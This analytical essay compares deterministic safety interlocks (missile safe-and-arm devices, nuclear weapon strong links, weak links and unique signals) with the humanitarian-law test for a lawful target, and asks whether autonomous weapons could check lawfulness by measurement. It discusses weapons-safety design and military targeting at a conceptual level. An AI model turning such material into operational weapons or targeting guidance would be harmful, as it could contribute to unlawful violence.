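# Deterministic interlocks and the condition of a lawful target

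## Interlocks and the legal test for a target

An interlock is a device that blocks an action, such as arming a warhead or releasing a bomb, unless stated conditions hold. Weapons engineers have used interlocks for decades to prevent accidental explosions. The claim at issue is that if a weapon picks its own targets with trained software, no interlock with a fixed, readable rule can keep it from attacking the wrong ones, because "this target may lawfully be attacked" is not a condition a device can check by measurement.

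*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2021) defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Each weapon has a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that it treats as a target, and it strikes when its sensors detect a match. The people who configure and activate the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. In some systems, engineers write the profile by hand, as for a missile that homes on radar emissions. Others recognise targets with a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

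### What an interlock does

One can write an interlock as a function. Let s stand for everything the device measures, such as acceleration, air pressure or elapsed time. The interlock maps every possible s to one of two outputs:

f(s) = permit, if C(s) is true; otherwise f(s) = inhibit

Here C is a condition that engineers wrote down in advance. An interlock is deterministic when it always gives the same output for the same input, by a rule that people can read and check. A trained neural network with frozen parameters can also be repeatable, but it doesn't meet this definition because nobody can read the condition it applies from its parameters.

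An ordinary missile already has an interlock, the safe-and-arm device. According to Fowler's design guide for US Navy engineers, *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (1999), the device keeps the warhead from arming during shipping, handling and storage, then arms it at the proper time. In the basic mechanical version, a barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the less sensitive main explosive. The barrier keeps the main explosive from going off even if the detonator does, and moving the barrier aside arms the weapon.

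When the rocket motor fires, the missile undergoes an acceleration that it experiences at no other point in its service life. This acceleration shifts a mass inside the device against its springs, which frees a rotor, and then turns the rotor out of the safe position. The device must also delay arming until the weapon has left what Fowler calls the safe-separation envelope, the space around the launching ship or aircraft within which an explosion would endanger the crew. Acceleration can be used for this too, since distance follows from acceleration and time. A missile that starts from rest and accelerates at ten times gravity for one second travels about 49 metres (½ × 98 × 1²). A mechanism that needs sustained acceleration to complete its travel therefore measures distance roughly, without a computer. In this case, C is "acceleration has stayed above a threshold for long enough to carry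 the weapon past the safe distance."

The US military standard for these devices, MIL-STD-1316, allows no more than one safety failure in a million opportunities before the intended start of arming. Engineers can hardly demonstrate a rate that low by testing. The standard therefore requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical environments. Engineers then need to demonstrate a rate of only one failure in a thousand for each feature, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. This multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, so it does not apply to two mechanical locks that depend on one housing, as in Fowler's example. According to a US military briefing, *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), the two-environment rule dates from the Second World War; fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly had a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone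 to going off unintentionally. The record since then is good. By 1999 the US Navy had put into service more than 175,000 devices of one acceleration-armed family, the first of which was developed in 1957, without a single safety failure.

Much of this success comes from the choice of signal. Fowler advises designers to pick a stimulus that occurs nowhere else in the weapon's life, to sense it inside the device, and to couple it to the lock as directly as possible. He warns against using a signal that merely represents the event, such as a voltage on a line, because a similar voltage can occur at any time. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), a US Army slide deck, includes a more modern example. In a proposed design, the munition's guidance processor signals to the fuze that an accelerometer has sensed ten g for eight seconds. The quiz treats this design as invalid,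 and one of the reasons listed as answer choices is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

A falling bomb provides no distinctive launch signal, and Fowler reports that bomb fuzes tend to need much more complex safety systems than missile fuzes for that reason. Nuclear weapons instead use safety switches built to respond only to an engineered signal that accidents are very unlikely to reproduce. In these terms, the claim about targets is that lawfulness comes with no such signal, natural or engineered.

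None of these devices affects whom the weapon hits, and a missile arms the same way whether it is heading for a hospital or a tank. Fowler notes that the safety requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally do not apply to the target-detecting function. He wants engineers to keep the safe-and-arm device separate from everything else on board so that other requirements do not make it less safe.

### Why engineers want one in front of learned software

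With an interlock between the targeting software and the weapon, engineers no longer have to trust the software with release. The two sit in series, so that the weapon fires only if the software selects a target and the interlock permits:

release = (software selects a target) AND (f(s) = permit)

The weapon stays safe while f(s) is "inhibit", whatever the software outputs. A proof that the weapon never releases when C is false therefore has to cover the interlock, its sensors and its wiring, which may amount to a handful of parts or a few hundred lines of code. It doesn't have to cover the software's millions or billions of trained parameters.

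Testing the learned software directly is a poor substitute for an interlock. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in a million independent trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. The result then covers only conditions like those of the test, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones.

The guarantee depends on where s comes from. The rule "permit if the classifier's score for 'tank' exceeds 0.95" is deterministic and anyone can read it, but a wrong score above 0.95 opens the interlock, so the engineers still have to trust the classifier. The quiz's fuze has the same fault, because it uses another processor's report in place of a measurement.

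It also covers only C. In engineering, a safety property is a statement of what must never happen, precise enough to check, such as "the warhead never arms inside the safe-separation envelope". For targeting, people would like a statement such as "the weapon never attacks anything that it may not lawfully attack", and the dispute is over whether any condition on s expresses it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

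A necessary condition must be met for an attack to be lawful and authorised. A sufficient condition makes the attack lawful by itself. Much of the disagreement about interlocks arises because some people have a necessary condition in mind and others a sufficient one.

Suppose an interlock permits an attack if and only if condition C is met. If C is necessary for an attack to be lawful, the interlock never blocks a lawful attack and stops some unlawful ones, but it permits unlawful attacks that meet C. If C is sufficient, the interlock permits no unlawful attacks, although it may block some lawful ones. The safety property for targeting holds only when every attack the interlock permits is lawful.

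Suppose a commander confines a weapon to a square ten kilometres on a side, between two and four in the afternoon. An authorised attack must stay within those limits, and an interlock can check them with a satellite-navigation receiver and a clock. But this interlock would not stop the weapon from firing on a school bus that was inside the square at three o'clock.

An interlock that always inhibits gives a trivial sufficient condition, because its P is empty and so lies inside any L, but it makes the weapon useless. It is harder to find a sufficient condition that still lets the weapon do something useful. Fuze designers face a milder form of this problem. Their devices have to combine a safety failure rate of one in a million with a reliability as high as 0.995, and Fowler observes that a change that makes the device safer does not normally make it more reliable.

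A condition can also be sufficient for one purpose but not another. "Launched, and past the safe distance" is nearly sufficient for the launching crew's safety, but it is no evidence about the people at the target. Two engineers can agree that an interlock works perfectly and still disagree about whether it solves the problem, if one is thinking of accidents on deck and the other of civilians in a street.

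### What the law requires of a target

The legal test comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Lawyers call this basic rule the principle of distinction.

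An object must meet two requirements under Article 52(2). It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature. A mountain pass may contribute by its location, a hotel by its use once a headquarters moves in, and a half-built barracks by its purpose, meaning the use the enemy intends for it. The hotel may look the same from the air on the day the headquarters arrives and on the day it leaves. The military advantage can also change. A bridge on the enemy's supply route on Monday may be behind the attacker's own lines by Friday, when destroying it would no longer give the attacker any advantage.

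Under Article 52(3), if an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not. With narrow exceptions, Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they qualify as military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses.

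The legal test for a person starts with membership in a party's armed forces. Under Article 43, those members are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Article 50 defines civilians as roughly everyone outside the armed forces and the militias and levies that count alongside them. Under the same article, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaty does not define direct part. *Interpretive Guidance*, written by the legal adviser Nils Melzer and published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the organisation's institutional position on the phrase and does not claim to change binding law. Under the guidance, an act must meet three criteria, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains. Threshold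 of harm means that the act must be likely to impair the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death or destruction among protected people and objects. Direct causation means that the act must cause that harm in one step. Belligerent nexus means that the act must serve one side of the conflict against the other, so a man who shoots at soldiers in order to rob them does not meet it. Many commentators contest parts of the guidance, particularly how long "such time" lasts for people who fight by night and farm by day.

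Some acts that can qualify as participation in hostilities can be hard to detect. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025), who defends the legality of many autonomous weapons, gives the examples of serving as a lookout, calling in mortar strikes on a mobile phone and carrying supplies to combat units.

Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight). This covers a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. A soldier who is a lawful target therefore stops being one when he drops his rifle and raises his hands, and becomes one again if he then tries to run away, all of which can happen within half a minute. Article 42 protects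 a person who parachutes from an aircraft in distress but not airborne troops, so a parachutist's status depends on why he jumped.

The prohibition extends to people whom the attacker "should" recognise as hors de combat in the circumstances, so an attacker who misses evident signs breaches it even if the mistake is sincere. How much an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. Wood contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at the person in front of him, with a pilot overhead, who can do neither.

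### Which states these rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Several of these six states have large arms industries, so their absence from the treaty matters for autonomous weapons.

Customary law fills much of that gap. It arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have ratified a treaty. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*, customary law contains a definition similar to Article 52's, which applies in both wars between states and civil wars. The guide also lists civilian immunity, and its loss through direct participation, as customary rules for both kinds of conflict.

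States have agreed less about the rule of doubt. The US military's Law of War Manual long denied that customary international law contains one. The legal publication Lawfare contrasts the 2016 edition, under which "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", with the 2023 edition, and calls the change a reversal. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense's announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes this presumption as a legal duty. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the manual's earlier objection that a presumption could tempt defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians, and so put more civilians at risk.

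Under Article 50 of the treaty, doubt triggers protection, whereas the American manual starts from protection and lets information displace it. The effect on an interlock is nearly the same, since both set the default to "inhibit", as a fuze engineer would, and require the attacker to find grounds for attack. Neither gives a numerical threshold for the doubt that should prevent an attack.

### Lawful object, lawful attack

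Everything so far concerns whether a target is lawful. An attack can still be unlawful even when its target is indisputably lawful. An ICRC casebook sets out the requirements in order. The attacker may use only weapons and tactics that the law does not prohibit. The attacker may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities and military objectives. An attack on one of these must still pass a further test of its incidental effects on civilians and civilian objects.

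An attack must also be proportionate. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that will foreseeably kill civilians can therefore be lawful, depending on how the harm compares with the advantage, and the treaty gives no common unit for comparing them.

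Wood's hypothetical case shows how the proportionality of an attack can change while the target stays the same. An enemy command centre, usually with five to ten civilians inside, stands in a city next to an office building that holds a few dozen workers during office hours. Wood supposes that the centre is valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb that destroys only the command centre therefore satisfies proportionality. A larger bomb that would bring down both buildings also satisfies it at midnight, when the offices are empty and the expected deaths stay under twenty. At noon the expected deaths exceed twenty, so the same attack would be disproportionate even though the command centre is still a military objective.

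Article 57 also imposes precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and has no special protection. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This provision is the closest in the treaty to an interlock in form, because it has an "inhibit" output and takes as inputs the judgements that the other articles require.

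Put together, the rules form a conjunction:

lawful attack = lawful weapon AND lawful object AND feasible precautions AND civilian harm not excessive

The four terms are each necessary and are sufficient only together. A device that could identify an enemy tank with perfect accuracy would settle most of one term. Before release, an interlock would have to check the statement "This target may lawfully be attacked", which depends on all four terms because it covers both the object and the attack.

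It is disputed whether a machine may do any of this checking on its own. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways of reading such duties. On the first, the law regulates effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the anticipated and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make the evaluations. A perfect interlock would satisfy the first reading, but under the second an attack could still be unlawful because no person had made the judgement. Boulanin and colleagues find that the law gives no general answer about what type and degree of human involvement it requires.

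## How nuclear surety makes its safety property checkable

Nuclear surety means the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. A warhead must work when the president orders its use, even after thirty years in the stockpile, but it must not produce a nuclear explosion if the aircraft carrying it crashes and burns. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of each complete American weapon, began developing the present method in the late 1960s. They could not foresee every accident, so they built the method around a condition that a small device could check.

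### The property and its numbers

The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) contains the US criteria now in force. In normal environments, the storage, handling and operating conditions a weapon is built to withstand, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a crash, a lightning strike or a fire, the limit is one in a million per credible accident. Both limits apply until the weapon receives its "enabling input stimuli", the signals and physical conditions that operate its safety devices.

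The order also defines a detonation. It is a release of nuclear energy, within about a microsecond, equal to the explosion of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT or more. The safety property is therefore:

no nuclear release of four pounds of TNT or more before the enabling stimuli arrive

Every term in this statement is physical. Instruments can measure an energy release, and engineers can work out from the hardware whether a given signal would open a given switch, without knowing why the aircraft crashed or what was underneath it.

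The property is also narrow. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The chemical explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. None of this violated the property, because there was no nuclear detonation. The order covers scattered material under a separate requirement. Another criterion requires that if an accident sets off the chemical explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds must be no more than one in a million, without relying on any safety switch.

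The two main limits date from a letter that Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, sent to the Atomic Energy Commission in March 1968. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, describes the confusion that came before it. Some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation on the assumption that an accident had happened, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Walske's limit for accidents is conditional:

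P(nuclear detonation, given an accident) ≤ 10⁻⁶

A designer therefore cannot meet the requirement by arguing that crashes are rare. The current order states that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee, and the numerical limits specify how close a design must come to that assurance.

### What accidents did to earlier safety switches

The nuclear core of early American bombs stayed outside the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers moved to sealed weapons with the core inside. Safety then depended on switches that kept electrical energy away from the firing circuits.

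Many of these switches ran on ordinary aircraft power, which a loose wire could supply by accident in a crash. Others responded to acceleration or air pressure, but a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft undergoes much the same acceleration and pressure as one the crew drops on purpose.

Both weaknesses mattered on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 carrying two bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed with little damage. According to a memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, which Weaver cites, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage switch still set to "safe", prevented the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

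Designers had also relied on guesses about how damaged parts would behave. They assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come open in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*). Some short circuits could instead lead to more dangerous faults. When Sandia's safety group exposed parts to fire and other accident conditions, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group filled a room with burned circuit boards to show to managers and defence officials.

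The safety group also concluded that past accidents were too few to support a meaningful estimate. The United States counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If each accident had carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear detonation, there would still have been about a 52 per cent chance of none in all 32 (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). This record is therefore compatible with a risk per accident 20,000 times the limit that Walske set.

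### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The engineers stopped trying to predict how a whole weapon would behave in an accident and designed a few components whose behaviour they could predict. They arranged these components so that safety did not depend on how the rest of the weapon behaved. They called the scheme Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and it has three principles.

Isolation means keeping the parts essential to a detonation away from any energy that could operate them. Designers enclose these parts in a barrier, usually metal, and call the space inside the exclusion region. The weapon also has to work, so the barrier needs a gateway, called a strong link. This is a robust switch that blocks energy from entering the region until it receives the right signal.

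Incompatibility means that the enabling signal must be unlike anything an accident would supply. For example, designers should not use the voltage of a common commercial power supply, because a weapon could come into contact with that voltage by chance (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*).

Inoperability deals with accidents so severe that the barrier or the strong link may fail. The weapon cannot detonate without a part called the weak link, which fails early and irreversibly under stress. Once it has failed, energy that enters the exclusion region can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

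Donnell combines these principles in a definition of assured safety, which one can write as a condition that must hold at every moment before authorised use:

safe = isolation intact OR an essential part already irreversibly dead

The weapon becomes unsafe only if isolation fails first. This condition mentions no particular accident.

Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the firing system of one missile warhead to a vault. Two strong links control shutters inside the weapon, one electrical and one magnetic. Each shutter opens only when its strong link receives a unique signal.

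Two strong links meet the one-in-a-million limit in the same way as the two safety features of a conventional fuze, because each is designed to have a failure probability below one in a thousand. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) explains that each strong link has its own, unrelated signal to keep the two independent, so an accident that produced one signal would be no closer to producing the other. In normal environments, a third switch brings the figure to one in a billion (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³).

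### A crash and then a fire

Wolfgang works through an accident in which a vehicle carrying a warhead crashes and brings down a power line. He assumes the crash destroys the ordinary internal safety switch, so electrical energy gets past it and reaches the strong links. These stay locked because the current from a power line does not contain the unique signal, and the barrier keeps the energy out everywhere else. The weak link is still intact, so the weapon could in principle work. At this point its safety comes entirely from isolation, which incompatibility supports.

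If the vehicle's fuel then catches fire, engineers can no longer claim a one-in-a-thousand failure rate for each strong link as the temperature rises, and in a long enough fire both will fail. The weak link must have stopped working by then. Wolfgang calls this the thermal race and compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel lock. The lock eventually softens, but the ice cream melts long before that. Similarly, a small tube in a fire sprinkler melts and releases the water well before the heat can damage the steel sprinkler head.

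Designers can predict whether the weak link will fail before the strong link only if both are exposed to the same fire. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, they therefore ideally put the two links in the same place. The weak link must also survive decades of ordinary handling, because the weapon will not work once that link has failed.

Inoperability depends on properties such as melting temperature, which engineers can measure in a laboratory without knowing how a fire started or how long it will burn.

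### How the unique signal works

The strong link needs a signal that people can send reliably and that accidents will almost never produce. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes a sequence of two types of events, labeled A and B. A strong link that allows only one attempt uses a sequence of 24 events.

The events travel one at a time from an input device to the strong link. There, a mechanism compares each event with the next entry in a fixed pattern, which is typically cut into steel teeth. If the event is correct, the mechanism advances by one position and waits. If it is wrong, the mechanism locks in a safe condition. Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze with a two-way choice at every step and no way back, so that a single wrong turn ends the attempt. If k is the number of correct events so far, the rule is:

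correct next event: k becomes k + 1
wrong next event: lock
permit only when k = 24

This is a deterministic interlock. Some electrical disturbances neither advance the mechanism nor lock it, and these leave it where it was.

The strong link responds only to whether each event is an A or a B, and only the order of the As and Bs matters for safety. Spray and Cooper imagine an accident that connects a radio operator's voice circuit to the strong link's input. The meaning of the operator's words would not affect the mechanism, which might register "Yes!" and "No!" as the same event.

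Most modern weapons have one strong link for human intent and another for trajectory. The Department of Defense explains that the weapon is not allowed to store the signal for intent, so a person has to enter it. A subsystem that senses the warhead's flight often stores the signal for trajectory and supplies it if the warhead follows its expected path.

Between the input device and the strong link there may be long cables and several computers, and nobody can predict what a burning computer will transmit. Spray and Cooper therefore limit what this channel can contain. It must carry one event at a time, treat every event in the same way and store no information about the pattern. To test for stored information, they suggest asking what engineers would have to change in the channel if the pattern were different. If nothing would have to change, the channel holds no information about the pattern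 that it could release by accident. The engineers then need to show safe behaviour in an accident only for the input device and the strong link.

### The arithmetic of 24 events

If an accident produced As and Bs at random, with equal odds and no connection between one event and the next, the chance of matching any given pattern of 24 would be:

(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

This is about 6 in 100 million. Spray and Cooper consider it a mistake to stop at this figure, because a weapon's response to damage is not necessarily random, even though it is unknown and in practice unknowable. Cable layouts, materials and software make some responses more likely than others, so a pattern has to be safe even under the bias that is worst for it.

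Consider a pattern of 23 As followed by one B. At equal odds it is as safe as any other. But suppose that damage to the weapon makes A much more common, so that each event is an A with probability 23/24. The chance of a match becomes:

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

That is about 1.6 per cent, or more than 260,000 times the figure for equal odds.

The remedy is to use 12 As and 12 Bs. If p is the probability of an A, the chance of producing the pattern is p¹² × (1 − p)¹², which is largest when p is one half. Any bias towards A or B therefore makes a match less likely. If nine events in ten were As, for example, the chance would fall to about 3 in 10 trillion. The designers no longer have to assume that As and Bs are equally likely, because that is now the worst case.

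An accident can also create a connection between successive events. Spray and Cooper give the example of a live wire that swings back and forth between two others, producing an A at one and a B at the other. The swinging wire would reproduce a pattern that alternates A and B throughout, even though that pattern has 12 of each. If A always follows B and B always follows A, the probability of a match is 1 once the first A has occurred.

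Designers therefore balance the pairs as well. A sequence of 24 events contains 23 overlapping pairs. In Spray and Cooper's balanced example, A follows A six times, B follows A six times, A follows B five times and B follows B six times. The most dangerous accident of this kind would be one that produced pairs in exactly those proportions. After an A, the next event would be equally likely to be an A or a B. After a B, it would be an A with probability 5/11 and a B with probability 6/11. Multiplying across all 23 pairs gives:

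(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 1.2 in 10 million. The calculation leaves out the first event, and including it would roughly halve the result. With equal odds, and the first event still left out, the probability is (1/2)²³, which is also about 1.2 in 10 million. The worst possible bias between neighbouring events therefore barely changes the probability of the balanced pattern, though it makes the alternating pattern certain.

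Cooper uses a roulette wheel to explain why the signal consists of two types of event, sent separately. If a wheel with four sectors is badly unbalanced, a single spin could be nearly certain to land on one particular sector. If a wheel with two sectors is spun twice, the chance of landing on the first sector and then the second is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of landing on the first sector in one spin. That product cannot exceed one quarter, however unbalanced the wheel is. When the events are sent separately, an accident must be biased toward the correct event each time to reproduce the signal, and a balanced pattern keeps changing which event is correct.

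### What the calculation leaves out

Spray and Cooper warn that these results are not absolute measures of the probability that an accident will produce the signal. The calculation covers only accidents in which each event depends on at most the one before it. For example, the pattern ABBA repeated six times has 12 events of each type and nearly equal numbers of each pair of consecutive events, but a process in which each event depended on the previous two could produce it with certainty after the first two events.

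No pattern is safe against every form of dependence, since any given sequence could come from some imaginable process. The designers therefore also use rules drawn from engineering experience. A pattern may not have more than four identical events in a row, because natural processes tend to continue once they have begun. It should not be periodic or symmetrical, and it should contain as little repetition as possible. Computer programs sort through all of the nearly 17 million candidates and leave a few tens.

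The length of 24 is partly an engineering judgement. Spray and Cooper choose a length that can absorb a loss of two to three orders of magnitude, to allow for weaknesses that nobody has recognised. If the balanced pattern were a thousand times likelier than calculated, its chance of occurring would be about 1.2 in 10,000, still well inside the subsystem's limit of one in a thousand. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988), an earlier Sandia report, notes that analysts often neglect dependence altogether.

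Lock-up also matters to these figures because it limits an accident to one attempt. Some older strong links could be reset remotely, so an electrical fault might have caused many attempts before anyone noticed it. The designers of one such device assumed that a fault could persist for 30 days and used 47 events.

An accident might also defeat isolation without producing the signal. Cooper counts three routes: accidental generation of the signal, an electrical bypass and a mechanical bypass. When the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum. If the electrical and mechanical routes each had a chance of 4 in 10,000, the subsystem's total would be about 8 in 10,000, and the signal's share would be negligible. The long pattern is meant to make the signal so unlikely to occur by accident that engineers can concentrate on the barrier, the strong link and the weak link.

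### Why the condition can be checked

The designers of a strong link choose the signal and build the devices that send and recognise it. Because they don't need to find a natural sign that a nuclear detonation is appropriate, they can discard millions of patterns and keep one unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. Designers who rely on a natural signal, such as the acceleration of a falling bomb, have less freedom. Donnell describes the unique signal as the response to accidents like Goldsboro because, unlike a fall, it indicates human intent.

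Blocking is also always safe before authorised use, because a strong link that stays shut cannot violate the property. Designers can therefore make the link lock up after any wrong event, without having to weigh one danger against another during an accident.

Blocking makes the weapon less reliable, as it does with conventional fuzes. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always work on the president's order and never go off otherwise. In the late 1950s the Army resisted Sandia's proposal to add a sensing switch to missile warheads, arguing that another switch would make them less reliable. A dud is a military failure, but it does not violate the safety property.

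The safety property is also easier to check because accidents do not adapt. According to Spray and Cooper, the patterns are usually unclassified because they are designed to differ from the effects of fire, impact and stray current. Other measures, including guards, codes and rules that require two people to be present, are meant to prevent deliberate misuse. The strong link for intent checks only that the signal has arrived, so the people who gave the order remain responsible for the choice of target and the legality of the strike.

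### Design in place of trials

Donnell states that "It is impossible to test-in safety". Tests in severe accident conditions destroy expensive hardware, and for some conditions no suitable facilities exist. Even with unlimited money, no number of tests could cover every possible accident. Wolfgang adds that directly verifying a one-in-a-million failure rate would take far more parts than anyone will ever make for the weapons.

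The engineers instead divide the claim into smaller ones that they can examine separately:

- Without its unique signal, the strong link stays locked.
- While the strong link is locked and the barrier is whole, energy that could cause a detonation stays outside the exclusion region.
- Heat or force severe enough to break the barrier or the strong link kills the weak link first.
- A fault that defeats one of the two safety subsystems does not defeat the other.

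The first claim rests on a mechanism that people can inspect and on the arithmetic of the pattern. The second and third rest on what Donnell calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as electrical conductivity, strength and melting temperature. The fourth requires engineers to search the design for shared causes of failure. A test programme gives evidence about accidents that resemble the tests, but these claims, if they are true, cover every accident in which the materials behave as expected, including those nobody has imagined. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories make this coverage an explicit aim, calling for designs that need "the fewest specific environment assumptions".

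Engineers still test components to confirm the properties on which the argument depends, and they take weapons out of the stockpile throughout its life to check that the parts have not changed. They also control the manufacture of safety-critical parts closely, because the argument applies only to weapons that match the drawings. In the reviews Donnell describes, the designers alone have to prove that the design is safe, while independent assessors try to show that it isn't. Weaver reports that the laboratories now support their one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion claims without underground nuclear tests and with only limited testing of other kinds.

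The assurance is not complete. Donnell acknowledges that some aspects of any design fall short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies. Cooper points out that the limit applies to "credible" accidents, and "credible" has no precise mathematical meaning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Perfect Record* adds that assessors have little data on an event that has never happened, that they may overlook ways it could happen, and that their models may not adequately reflect human error. These doubts concern whether a weapon meets the condition, which is itself clear enough for assessors to argue about particular parts.

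Donnell suggests that similar ideas could make conventional weapons safer. His examples include a missile that destroys itself if it veers off course and a warhead that recognises its authorised users and disables itself if anyone else tampers with it. For nuclear weapons, he mentions a device that would block detonation except at the correct location and, potentially, the correct time. None of these safeguards requires the weapon to determine what it is about to hit.

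## The view that lawfulness cannot be reduced to a measurable condition

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argues that a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants because nobody can give it a definition of a civilian. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman write that nobody has "an adequate definition of a civilian that can be translated into a recognition algorithm". They don't find one in the law either, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian negatively, as someone who is not a combatant.

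A negative definition of "civilian" is enough for a reader who can already recognise combatants, but it gives a programmer no features to look for. Sharkey and Suchman also doubted that sensors could establish much more than that something is human. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but even with a perfect picture of a man at a crossroads, a programmer would still have to write down what makes him a civilian.

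An interlock needs a written definition because it applies a readable condition C that engineers wrote in advance. A learned component arguably does not, because it learns from labelled examples, although people still have to label those examples correctly. A missing definition is therefore a more serious problem for the interlock than for the targeting software behind it.

Suchman's *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, describes what the rule demands of a person. A soldier ordered to attack only combatants must still work out who is a combatant in a particular street. He does this through situational awareness, an understanding of his surroundings that includes politics, culture and the local population as well as military facts. Suchman argues that anyone following a rule for action has to do this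 kind of work. She considers it useful that rules are open in this way, because nobody can list the conditions of combat in advance. But a machine needs designers who can specify unambiguously when it should act.

Suchman also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who wrote in the 1980s about the software for a proposed American missile defence. Software is correct, in his sense, if it carries out its specification. It is reliable in use only if the specification also suits the situation, and simulated tests cannot guarantee that. A proof that a weapon never releases when condition C is false shows that the software is correct, but provides no evidence that C picks out lawful targets.

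Suchman concludes that autonomous systems are reliable only as far as people can specify, engineer and stabilise the conditions in which they operate. The designers of nuclear safety devices did all three, but combat differs from the problem they solved in at least four ways.

### Affiliation, function and intent

The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If he is stealing for the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he takes part, but if he is stealing for personal gain, he is not taking a direct part in hostilities and keeps his protection. His physical actions may be the same in either case.

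Sharkey and Suchman give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. It compares the signal with a database and attacks the source if the radar is not friendly. It cannot detect what the site is used for, so it cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school or hospital. An enemy radar on a hospital roof might still be a military objective, but a lawful attack would have to take the patients into account.

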